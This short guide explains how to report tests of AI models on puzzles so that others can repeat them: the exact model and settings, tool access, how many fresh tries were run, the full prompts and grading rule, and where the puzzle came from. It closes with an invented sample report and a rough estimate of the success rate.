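A post about a puzzle is much more useful if readers can repeat the test and judge how far to trust the result. They need to know:

- The exact model, the date, the app or service, and the reasoning setting. "ChatGPT" can mean several models, and the same model may pass with thinking on and fail with it off.
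- Whether the model could search the web or run code, and whether earlier messages or a custom prompt were in the conversation.
- How many times the tester tried, each time in a new conversation, and how many tries were right, wrong or unfinished.
- What else the tester tried. If this was the one failure among 30 questions, readers should hear about the other 29.
- The full prompt, the transcripts and the rule for grading. If the puzzle has to stay private, the tester can post its hash and a similar example.
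- Where the puzzle came from, and when it or anything close to it first appeared online.

Adding a changed version of the puzzle to a post is more useful than praising or mocking the first answer. This could be the gift card version of the car wash puzzle, or a new crossword grid with the same names. If the post compares models with people, it should report how many people took the test and how the tester found them.

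A user can report all of this in a few lines. An invented report on the crossword might give the model's full name and date, then continue: "I used the highest reasoning setting and allowed code but not web search. I ran ten tries in new chats: seven were correct, two had wrong names, and one stopped at 20 minutes. The grid was made that morning. The prompt and transcripts are attached." A reader could work out from the seven successes in ten that the true success rate on that grid is probably between 35% and 93%, and could rerun the grid with code switched off.
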